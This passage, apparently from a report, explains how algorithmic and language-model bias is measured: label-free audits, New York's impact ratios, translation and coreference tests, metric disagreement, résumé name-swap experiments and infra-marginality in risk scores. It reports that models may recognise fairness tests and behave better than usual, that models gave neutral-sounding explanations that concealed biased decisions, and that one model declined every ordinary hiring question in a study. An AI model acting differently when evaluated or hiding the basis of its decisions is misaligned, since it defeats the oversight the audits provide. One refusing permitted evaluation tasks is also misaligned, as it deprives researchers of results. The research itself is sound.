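Better statistics cannot fully solve the problem, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. In their setting, an auditor has one dataset with decisions and addresses and another, such as a census, with race and addresses. Neither dataset links a person's race to a decision, so several different racial gaps in decisions can fit the same data.

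The third row of the table shows how to find the possible values. In the high-income area, 69 of the 100 applicants got loans and 30 belong to B, so anywhere from 0 to 30 members of B could have got one. In the low-income area, 34 applicants got loans. Only 30 people there belong to A, so at least 4 of the 34 must belong to B, and all of them could. Group B therefore received between 4 and 64 of the 103 loans. If *x* is that number, and each group has 100 people in total, the gap in percentage points is

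*(103 − x) − x = 103 − 2x*

which lies between −25 and 95. The data do not reveal which group did better. A million applicants with the same proportions would give the same range, because the uncertainty doesn't come from the size of the sample. With a real sample, Kallus and colleagues add a confidence interval around the range.

The range narrows as the proxy better predicts either the person's group or the decision. In the first row of the table, the address fully determines the decision, so the only possible gap is 40. Kallus and colleagues found a wide range when they used location and income as proxies in a mortgage study. The ranges were narrow when they used genetic data as a proxy for race in a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

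An auditor can also get a single figure by assuming that race and approval are unrelated among people with the same proxy values, which makes the weighted estimate correct. Kallus and colleagues think this is often unrealistic, because a surname and an address rarely capture everything that links race to a decision. But some assumption is unavoidable. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) proves that inferred labels alone are not enough to determine whether a ranking is fair either.

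Elzayn, Black and colleagues, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, narrow the range by using the true group of a small number of people. They calculate the weighted gap and also the slope of a straight line that relates approval to the probability of belonging to A. The true gap lies between these two figures if both of the following are true on average:

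1. Among people with the same estimated probability, members of A do better than members of B.
2. Among people in the same group, those with a higher estimated probability of belonging to A do better.

The result also holds if both relationships run the other way. The people whose group is known allow the auditor to check this condition.

For instance, suppose approval rates are 80% for A and 70% for B in the high-income neighbourhood, and 60% and 50% in the low-income one. The true gap is 18 points, and the weighted gap is about 10. Overall approval differs by 24 points between the areas, and their probabilities differ by 0.4, so the slope is 24 / 0.4 = 60. The range of 10 to 60 is wide, but it shows that B is worse off. Kallus and colleagues' method gives −36 to 70, which includes zero and so doesn't show which group is worse off. In the third row of the table, B does better within each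 area, so the condition fails. The weighted gap is 14 and the slope is about 88, and the true gap of −7 lies outside that range.

Elzayn and colleagues tested their method on predictions of voter turnout in six southern states, with 150,000 voters per state and the true race of only 1,500. Their ranges for the gap between Black voters and others almost always showed its direction, and were on average 3.8 times narrower than the ranges from Kallus and colleagues' method, which ran from −50 to 50 points. On a smaller set of criminal-justice records, in which half the people had known labels, the ranges were only 1.7 times narrower.

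A random sample of 1,500 people with known race could also give a direct estimate. If a fifth of them were Black, the 95% margin of error would be at most about 6 points, so an auditor should check whether the more complicated method improves on that. Both approaches depend on the labelled people being representative. The US tax authority doesn't record race, so researchers studying its audits matched some taxpayers to voter registration records, which cover only people who registered. Meta has asked users about their race through an outside survey company, so its sample depends on who responds.

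### Signals that give different answers

In tests of language models, researchers choose the group themselves but have to signal it to the model. Many use a first name and assume that other signals would give similar results. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts and three models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2). In the prompts, users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer had broken the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

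The researchers signalled the user's group with a first name, an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male", or earlier conversations from a real person in that group. For race, they also rewrote prompts in African American English. They measured how each signal changed the answers compared with the same prompts without it. The changes for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of signal was the same. For users of the same race, the changes from different types of signal correlated at only about 0.66. The type of signal therefore affected the answers more than the user's group did.

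For both race and gender, at least two signals gave significant gaps in opposite directions in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Tonneau and colleagues used the majority direction as the reference, and a single signal contradicted it in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. However, the majority could be wrong, and the racial gaps measured with names or earlier conversations tended to be close to zero. The study is therefore stronger evidence against relying on one signal than for large biases.

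One reason for the disagreement is that models often don't recognise the signal. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified 99.3% of users described as Black, between 8.6% and 35.6% of those with typically Black names, and under 2% of those represented by earlier conversations. So a test that uses names and finds no gap may show only that the model didn't associate the names with a race.

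The signals also differ in length, vocabulary and subject. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers showed larger gaps in response to dialect than the other models' did. It may have reacted to the wording without inferring the user's race. People who write that way would still get different advice, even if the result doesn't measure a response to race itself. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic signals and reporting each result separately instead of averaging them.

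### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers deal with missing labels. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers that use automated tools to help make hiring or promotion decisions must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool. Violations can lead to civil penalties.

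The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 / 40, or 0.75. For tools that give scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The ratio does not show the absolute size of the gap, since rates of 4% and 3% also give 0.75.

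Auditors leave people of unknown sex or race out of the relevant ratios and report how many there were. The city's guidance does not let them fill the gaps with inferred labels. This avoids the errors described above, but the people left out can matter a great deal. Consider these invented results:

| | Assessed | Selected | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Women | 400 | 120 | 30% |
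| Unknown | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The published ratio is 0.75. If the 60 selected people of unknown sex were all men and the 140 rejected ones were all women, the true rates would be 48% for men and 22% for women, and the ratio for women would be 0.46. In the opposite case, women would have the higher rate, 39% against 30%. Neither extreme is likely, but an auditor could publish the range alongside the ratio without guessing anyone's sex.

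The law has also been hard to enforce. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city's agency had found one.

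The agency had particular trouble detecting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, according to a Comptroller's statement reprinted in 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has promised improvements, but for now the published ratios come only from employers that chose to comply and may not represent hiring tools across the city.

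## Whether bias scores agree with one another and with decisions

New York's impact ratios describe decisions about real applicants, but a WinoBias score does not. The score matters to real people only if software they depend on makes the same mistakes, or if it predicts how a system will treat them in other ways. Researchers have mostly tested this indirectly, by checking whether one bias score predicts another.

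### From a pronoun to a translation

Translation shows most clearly how a coreference error can affect readers. The English word "doctor" has no gender, but a Spanish translator has to choose between "doctor" and "doctora". In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. A system that misses this may write "el doctor" and "la enfermera", and Spanish readers will think the doctor is a man.

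Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, measured how often this happens. They combined the sentences of Winogender and WinoBias into WinoMT, a test of 3,888 sentences. Four commercial systems translated the sentences into up to eight languages, and two academic systems translated them into one language each. Software then found the translation of each occupation and read its gender from the form of the word. Native speakers checked samples and agreed with the software on 87% of them on average, and with one another on 90%.

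These four commercial results show how different the errors can be. Both gaps are differences in F1, in points:

| System and language | Correct gender | Masculine minus feminine | Stereotypical minus anti-stereotypical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google, Hebrew | 53.7% | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Microsoft, German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0% | 49.4 | 5.3 |

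Microsoft's German translations were equally good for women and men overall, but much worse for people in jobs unusual for their gender. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations had only a small stereotype gap, probably because the system used masculine forms nearly everywhere. A program that always used masculine forms would get about 47% of the sentences right and have no stereotype gap, because it would get the gender of female nurses wrong as often as that of female doctors.

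Stanovsky and colleagues also put "pretty" before each woman's occupation and "handsome" before each man's. Google's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian, even though the pronoun already settled the person's gender. The system evidently relied more on words near the occupation than on the pronoun. In one example, a janitor dislikes a baker "because she always messes up the kitchen". The Spanish translation made both workers masculine, which left "ella" ("she") with nobody to refer to. When "pretty" was added, the translation made the baker feminine.

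WinoMT tests each translation system as a whole, so a wrong gender doesn't necessarily come from a separate coreference program. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations* (2020) uses a coreference tool to work out the gender of the people in an English sentence, then gives the result to the translation system as labels on the words. If the tool links "she" to the nurse instead of the doctor, the translation system receives the wrong label for the doctor.

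In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) worked with the Dutch agency for employment and social security to look for bias in summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They took 70 texts requesting something, such as a loan or a job offer, and varied the person's gender, age and background. They had the models summarise each text, removed the demographic words, and asked a model to decide on the request from the summary alone. Gender made little difference to these decisions, but the models favoured women when they decided on the full texts. However, each text concerns one person's request, so a model has little opportunity to confuse two people, which is the error a coreference test measures.

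A woman would lose a job because of a translated reference letter only if the translation misrepresented her, the employer believed it, and the mistake changed the employer's decision. WinoMT measures only the translation, using invented sentences and systems from 2019. Errors in a database of facts extracted from news articles would have to pass through similar steps to affect a decision.

### Word associations and applications

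For several years, researchers often measured bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, instead of in applications. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias in embeddings predicts bias in applications.

The usual score, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), starts with a measure of how close two words' embeddings are. For an occupation *w*, it calculates

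*s(w) = average similarity of w to male words − average similarity of w to female words*

Suppose "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.30 to words like "he" and 0.20 to words like "she", so *s*, the difference, is 0.10. For "nurse", suppose the figures are 0.15 and 0.35, so *s* is −0.20. WEAT subtracts the average *s* of the typically female words from the average *s* of the typically male words, which gives 0.30 for these two words, and then divides by the standard deviation of *s* across all the words.

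Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made embeddings with many different levels of bias by removing some of the stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text, or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They then used each set of embeddings in a coreference system, which they tested on WinoBias, or in a hate speech detector for English or Spanish. If WEAT predicts bias in applications, embeddings with higher WEAT scores should produce larger gaps in the finished systems.

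For coreference, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found a moderate correlation between WEAT scores and bias in the system's decisions with word2vec embeddings, but none with fastText, which builds word embeddings from fragments of words. For hate speech detection, they found no consistent relationship, and some correlations were negative. They advised researchers to test applications directly and stop using WEAT to measure bias in models.

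Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two scores had measured different stereotypes. The WEAT lists contrasted career with family, and mathematics or science with the arts, while WinoBias is about occupations. When they calculated WEAT with the WinoBias occupations, its correlation with the WinoBias gap was between 0.83 and 0.91 for both kinds of embedding, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 with the original lists. For hate speech, the correlations stayed weak even with matching words.

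This is good evidence that biased word associations can carry over into a coreference system, but the high correlations are partly due to the study's design. Katô and Miyao varied the bias by moving the WinoBias occupations and similar words closer to male or female words, which directly changed the associations that both scores depend on. With the original lists, they moved the words for careers, mathematics and art instead. The results therefore don't show that WEAT would identify the less biased of two embeddings that hadn't been deliberately altered. Embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still produced a WinoBias gap of around 10 points.

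Orgad and Belinkov found that agreement between bias scores for language models also depends on the dataset. A score for gender information inside a model correlated strongly with bias in an application when they calculated both on the same dataset. When they calculated the internal score on WinoBias instead, it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the application's bias.

### Ten tests and ten models

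WEAT measures associations inside a program, so its failure to predict behaviour might not apply to tests of a model's output. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, compared ten output tests on the same ten language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. All the tests concerned gender and work. Together they had 268 items, 12 to 40 per test, covering 40 occupations.

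Guey and colleagues converted every result to a common scale, where a positive score means that a model follows stereotypes or favours men and a negative score means that it favours women. In the table, "size" is the average distance of the models' scores from zero, and "direction" is the average of the scores themselves.

| Test | What the model does | Size | Direction | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
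| Marked Personas | Writes descriptions of people | 0.57 | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| Hiring | Must choose between equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | +0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers opinion questions about work | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Reference Letters | Writes letters of recommendation | 0.14 | −0.04 | negative |
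| BOLD | Continues a text | 0.06 | −0.04 | negative |
| Discrim-Eval | Answers yes or no to a request | 0.04 | 0.00 | negative |

All eight tests detected bias, meaning that the 95% interval for its size excluded zero. The other two tests, BBQ and BiasAsker, use direct questions about stereotypes, and most of the models no longer gave stereotyped answers to them. On BiasAsker, the typical model answered "equal" 98% of the time, but Gemini 3 Flash did so only 45% of the time.

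The eight tests did not agree on which models were most biased. Mistral Large had the highest WinoBias score, 0.83, but a hiring score of zero. Qwen3-235B had the largest hiring bias, −0.83, but scored only 0.18 on WinoBias. Claude Sonnet 4 scored zero on WinoBias and 0.65 on Marked Personas. It declined every hiring question, so Guey and colleagues ranked only the other nine models.

They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every test ranks the models identically. If *m* tests each rank *n* models, add up the ranks that each model receives, and let *S* be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then, if there are no ties,

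*W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))*

With eight tests and nine models, the average rank total is 40. Under perfect agreement, the totals would be 8, 16, 24 and so on up to 72. With no agreement, each model would get a mix of high and low ranks, and its total would be near 40. W was 0.07, so the totals typically differed from 40 by only 5 or 6.

Random rankings also agree slightly by chance, with an average W of 1/*m*, or about 0.12 here. When Guey and colleagues shuffled the rankings 20,000 times, about 83% of the shuffles agreed at least as well as the real rankings (p = 0.83). A W above 0.23 would have been significant. The result rules out strong agreement, but with so few models, a weak tendency to agree could have gone undetected.

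### Noise or different kinds of bias?

Two tests can measure the same thing and still rank models differently if each has too few items. The last column of the table gives each test's reliability, which Guey and colleagues estimated by splitting its items in half, scoring every model on both halves and correlating the two sets of scores. A half-length test is less reliable than a full one, so they corrected the correlation *r* with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r* / (1 + *r*). For WinoBias, a correlation of 0.40 between the halves would give the reported reliability of 0.57.

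Roughly speaking, 57% of the variation in the models' WinoBias scores came from lasting differences between the models, and the rest came from the choice of sentences. This was the best of the ten results, but it is only moderate. The estimates are also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 12-item hiring test ran from −0.54 to 0.97.

The WinoBias figure is for a version with at most 40 items, while the original has 3,160 sentences. By the same formula, a test 79 times as long would have a reliability of about 0.99. That is too optimistic because WinoBias sentences overlap, but the full test could probably rank these models much more consistently than the short one. Guey and colleagues estimate that to reach a reliability of 0.8, the hiring test would need about 38 items, Marked Personas about 248 and BiasLab about 1,000.

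Low reliability limits how well two tests can agree. Even if they measure the same thing, their expected correlation is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For WinoBias and the hiring test, this limit is √(0.57 × 0.56), or about 0.56, but for BiasLab and OpinionQA it is only 0.07. Much of the disagreement could therefore be noise.

Guey and colleagues then added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, because the ten original models are fairly similar and models that differ more are easier to rank. Reliability improved from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. Agreement between the tests did not improve, with a W of 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone, neither significant. Only two of the six tests in this comparison rated the weaker models as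 more biased overall. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things.

The check is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The researchers did not run WinoBias or the hiring test, the two most reliable tests, on the weaker models. Of the six tests they did run, BiasLab and OpinionQA were still very unreliable, and Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval still had negative reliability. Scores this noisy would hardly agree even if the tests measured the same thing.

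The direction of the scores is better evidence. When Guey and colleagues resampled the items, the Marked Personas and WinoBias scores stayed positive in at least 98% of resamples, and the hiring test and BiasLab scores stayed negative in at least 95%, a stable difference that noise would not produce. The models followed stereotypes in free writing and coreference, but when they had to choose between a man and a woman with equal qualifications, they mostly chose the woman. Six of the nine models clearly favoured women in hiring, and the other three were close to neutral.

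These opposite directions may be consistent, because the scale equates following stereotypes with favouring men. Suppose a model chooses the woman for 60% of engineering jobs and 90% of nursing jobs. It favours women in both, but also follows the stereotype that women are better suited to nursing than to engineering.

The rankings also depend on whether models are ordered by the size of their bias or by its direction. In Guey and colleagues' published scores, WinoBias and the hiring test rank the nine models by size in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of about −0.6. If the models are ranked from most male-leaning to most female-leaning instead, the correlation is about +0.5. With only nine models, neither correlation is statistically significant. But the two tests may partly agree on which models lean more towards women, and disagree mainly on which model is closest to neutral.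 Across all eight tests, ranking by direction raised W from 0.07 to 0.21, just short of significance.

Guey and colleagues repeated the study for social class and age. For class, agreement was again no better than chance. For age, W was 0.32 and significant, but not after they left out the tests on which the models barely differed.

The study has other weaknesses besides the short tests. The researchers rebuilt all ten tests from published descriptions and did not check that their versions give the same scores as the originals. They developed BiasLab themselves and wrote the hiring test for this study, the only two tests that clearly favoured women. They also compared the scores only with one another, not with what happened to real people. The study is a good reason not to choose a model by its rank on a single short test, but it cannot show which test best predicts harm.

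### Stories, personas and language exercises

Comparing a test with tasks that people give to models comes closer to answering that question. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) call tests such as WinoBias "trick tests" because nobody outside research would ask a model such questions. They propose "RUTEd" evaluations, short for "realistic use and tangible effects".

The researchers had seven models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary users for product designers, and short texts for people learning English. They used the 40 WinoBias occupations, collected at least 30 texts for each occupation and task, and counted the pronouns to find out whether each text was about a man or a woman. They then calculated three scores: how closely the characters' genders followed stereotypes, how far each occupation was from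 an even split between men and women, and how far the texts leaned towards men overall. For comparison, they calculated the stereotype score on WinoBias and the other two scores from the word a model would add after a fragment such as "accountant is".

Of the three sizes of Llama 2 tested, the middle one, with 13 billion parameters, was the least biased on all three short tests. On the writing tasks, each of which had three scores, it was the least biased in two of the nine comparisons, while a size picked at random would be the least biased in three on average. The 13-billion-parameter model never had the best stereotype score, which was the score WinoBias was supposed to predict. Results for four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM were similar.

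Seven models from two families are a small sample, and the researchers wrote the prompts instead of collecting real ones. WinoBias and the writing tasks also measure different things, since a model could resolve every WinoBias pronoun correctly and still make every nurse in its stories a woman. Scores on the three writing tasks did not agree well with one another. Bias in bedtime stories did not predict bias in user profiles well, so making a test more realistic does not necessarily make its results apply to more tasks.

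### Résumés with the names changed

Researchers can test language models' hiring decisions fairly directly with a method from economics, in which employers receive fictitious applications that are identical except for the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 13 models whether to invite applicants for a phone interview. They used about 6,000 real American job adverts and 48,048 pairs of profiles, with a man's name on one profile in each pair and a woman's name on the other.

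GPT-3.5, from 2023, invited only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, a gap of 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. Gao and colleagues attribute the change to how companies trained models after 2023, but GPT-3.5 is the only model from that year in the comparison. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study by Rozado of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women.

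The preference fits the forced hiring choices in Guey and colleagues' study and is the opposite of what most people would expect from a poor WinoBias score. Someone who predicted from coreference results that current models would reject female engineers would probably get the direction of the bias wrong.

However, the direction of the bias also depends on what the model is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, in some cases three times as likely, and rated her as better qualified. They still recommended lower pay for women, in some models around 89 cents for every dollar offered to a man. An audit that covered only hiring would have missed this pay gap.

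In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), as in Guey and colleagues' study, some models described people in stereotyped ways that their hiring decisions might not reveal. The researchers told models that they had just hired a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and had them fill in a personality questionnaire about that person. Claude Opus 4.5 rated women as more emotional than men by 1.49 standard deviations in English and 2.04 in Korean. HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, showed almost no difference in English.

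### How the set-up of a hiring test changes the result

Small details of a hiring experiment can create or remove a gap in interview rates between groups. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with simple résumé tests in which models showed little bias when told not to discriminate. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to interview only the top 10% of candidates. With the same instructions not to discriminate, interview rates now differed by up to 12%, always in favour of women and Black candidates.

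A high standard may matter because it leaves more candidates near the borderline, where a slight preference can change the answer. The models' explanations for their decisions sounded neutral and did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal representations of race and gender, which reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every setting.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether a pattern from an earlier study of charitable aid also appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. In the earlier study, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking several together. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and did not find this pattern. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race or gender was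 significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

The order of the candidates affected their ranking about as much as their race or gender did. Among four applicants of varying quality, the one listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049. The difference could be due to chance, so the study does not establish that order matters more, and its title somewhat overstates the evidence.

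Vohra and Ravikiran also found a false gap in their own data. One reworded version of the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. In that part of the experiment, the Black names had mostly ended up on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 in the original test, against 3.39 for the applications with white names. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave both groups the same applications. The GAP coreference dataset had a similar imbalance between the groups it compared.

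The result can depend entirely on whether a model is allowed to call two candidates equal. Vohra and Ravikiran's models tied every set of applications that differed only in names, and every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), seven of nine models tied at least 94% of pairs when ties were allowed. When the models had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the candidate presented first. In these forced choices, comparisons with an Anglo candidate gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination in an audit like New York's. The disparity disappeared when ties were allowed again.

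Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to describe the purpose of a request in their own words. The responses described a test of fairness or bias for 89% of the sets with identical applications and different names. The figure was also 89% for sets that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so identical applications may have been enough to prompt this answer. When the applications also differed in quality, the figure was 2%, and the researchers still found no significant gaps.

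*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that models favoured non-white candidates when a job advert used inclusive language and penalised them when it stressed cultural fit. An employer could therefore pass a test with one advert and fail it with another. Name swaps detect only a response to the name, so they miss rules that disadvantage women without using gender, such as a penalty for career breaks.

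### Evidence that bias carries over

The strongest evidence that a bias score predicts behaviour in other settings comes from comparisons within a single model. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured the bias of four language models on WinoBias in two ways. First they compared the probabilities a model gave to the two occupations in each sentence as the next words of a text. Then they asked the model to choose between the occupations in a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples. For each of the 40 occupations, they calculated bias as the share of sentences with a masculine pronoun in which the model chose that occupation, minus the same share for sentences with a feminine pronoun.

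Bias in the models' raw predictions correlated with bias in their answers at 0.94 or more for every model. For example, a model that linked "he" to mechanics too readily in its raw predictions also did so in its answers. Changing the number of worked examples, or choosing examples that contradicted the stereotypes, could reduce the bias but left the correlations at 0.90 or above. None of the instructions the researchers tried reduced bias consistently. Correlations on BBQ were more mixed, at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

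Sivakumar and colleagues used the same WinoBias sentences in different question formats, so they showed that bias persists when the format changes, but not that bias in interpreting pronouns carries over to decisions about people. In a narrower case, Vohra and Ravikiran similarly found that it made no difference whether a model gave its hiring decision as text or through a command to other software.

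The amount of bias can also change greatly between tasks even when the correlation across occupations is high. For the largest Llama 3 model, the average bias fell from 22.0% in the raw predictions to 9.9% in multiple-choice answers without examples, while the pattern across occupations stayed much the same. If one model's bias halves in a new task and another's does not, their ranking can reverse even though each keeps its own pattern. Sivakumar and colleagues' results can therefore be consistent with the disagreement over rankings that Guey and colleagues found. A developer who sees that a model misreads female mechanics on WinoBias has good reason to expect similar errors in other pronoun tasks, but an employer choosing between two models still has to test both on its own adverts and applications.

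## Why error rates can differ without discrimination

A résumé experiment can change the name and keep everything else the same, but courts, banks and police forces decide about real people, who differ in many other ways. Even if every recorded outcome is correct, a classifier that applies the same rule to everyone can make more mistakes about one group than another.

### One rule and unequal mistakes

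Many of these classifiers give each person a risk score, the estimated probability of an outcome such as a new offence. The scores are calibrated if, in every group, about 60% of people with a score of 60% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. The decision-maker then chooses a threshold and flags everyone who scores above it.

The right threshold depends on costs and benefits. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, consider judges who decide whom to detain before trial. If *r* is the risk that a defendant commits a violent crime when released, *b* the benefit of preventing the crime and *c* the cost of detaining someone, detention is worthwhile when

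*r × b > c, or r > c / b*

If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, the threshold is 50%.

Suppose a court uses that threshold for 100 people from each of two groups, and its scores are perfectly calibrated:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People at 60% risk, all flagged | 50 | 20 |
| People at 20% risk, none flagged | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged, would reoffend | 30 | 12 |
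| Flagged, would not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged, would reoffend | 10 | 16 |
| Not flagged, would not reoffend | 40 | 64 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the classifier flags. It is 33% (20/60) for group A and 11% (8/72) for group B. The court also misses 25% of the reoffenders in A but 57% in B. Both differences make the court look harsher on A, although it treats people at the same risk alike.

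Precision, the share of flagged people who would reoffend, is 60% in both groups. The measures are linked by simple arithmetic:

*false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall*

The base rate of reoffending is 40% in group A and 28% in group B. If a classifier has the same precision and the same recall in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ, unless it makes no false positives.

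The dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, is a well-known example of this conflict. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it had a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones in Broward County, Florida. The software's developers replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that, in the same data, police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They fitted their own risk model, and at a 25% threshold its false positive rate was also much higher for black defendants. Yet the model was no worse at distinguishing reoffenders from non-reoffenders among black defendants. It ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time for black defendants and 75% for white ones.

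Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The margin is the risk at which the decision changes, here 50%. A court has a double standard if it detains people from one group at a risk it tolerates in the other. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the margin, so they also depend on how many people in each group are at high or low risk.

A false positive rate can therefore fall while a group's treatment gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that the authorities start to pursue minor drug offences, mostly against black people, and that courts release these low-risk defendants before trial. In the example above, suppose police arrest another 150 members of group A, all at 20% risk. The court flags none of them, and 120 of them would not reoffend. The false positive rate for A falls from 33% to 11% (20 / 180), the same as for B, because police arrested more people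 from A.

### The cost of equal error rates

The court could equalise the rates by flagging 20 of the 80 low-risk people in group B at random. That adds 16 false positives and raises B's false positive rate to 24 / 72, or 33%. But the court would then detain these 20 people while releasing everyone in A who has the same risk.

Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, measure such departures as the share of people whose decision differs from the one a single threshold would give. Here that share is 20 of 200, or 10%. They prove that the upper limit on this share is lower for more accurate classifiers, and find in experiments that constraints on group error rates often increase the share. Calculating it requires each person's true risk, which is seldom known.

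In the Broward County data, with a normal threshold of 25%, the optimal thresholds for equalising false positive rates would be about 31% for black defendants and 17% for white ones. (Corbett-Davies and Goel's text reverses these two figures, but their explanation that white defendants would face too strict a standard fits only the order given here.) They argue that this could harm both groups. The court would detain white defendants unnecessarily, and if most victims of violent crime know the offender, much of the harm from releasing high-risk black defendants would fall on black communities.

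Hardt and colleagues argued that requiring equal error rates encourages developers to collect better information about the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that developers could also comply by using worse information. They blurred the differences between high-risk and low-risk black defendants until the false positive rates were equal. At that point, the scores ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

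### Equal hit rates with a double standard

Researchers who study human decisions usually don't have risk scores. The benchmark test compares how often each group is subject to a decision, such as a police search. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which instead compares how often those decisions succeed. By this test, if searches of one group find drugs or weapons less often, officers are probably searching that group on weaker evidence. The share of searches that find something, called the hit rate, is the precision of the officers' decisions, so infra-marginality affects it too.

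Suppose officers search 100 people from group A, 50 with a 20% risk of carrying something illegal and 50 with a 60% risk. They find something on 10 + 30 = 40 people. They also search 100 people from group B, all with a 40% risk, and find something on 40. The hit rates are equal, so the outcome test detects no discrimination. But the officers search members of A at 20% risk and don't search members of B at the same risk, so A faces a stricter standard. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) also notes that officers may search one group on less evidence even when hit rates are equal.

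The outcome test can also find discrimination where there is none. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search every driver whose chance is above 10%. The hit rates are 75% for white drivers and 50% for black drivers, which wrongly suggests that officers search black drivers on weaker evidence.

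### Estimating the threshold

Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test, which estimates the level of suspicion at which officers search each group. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina:

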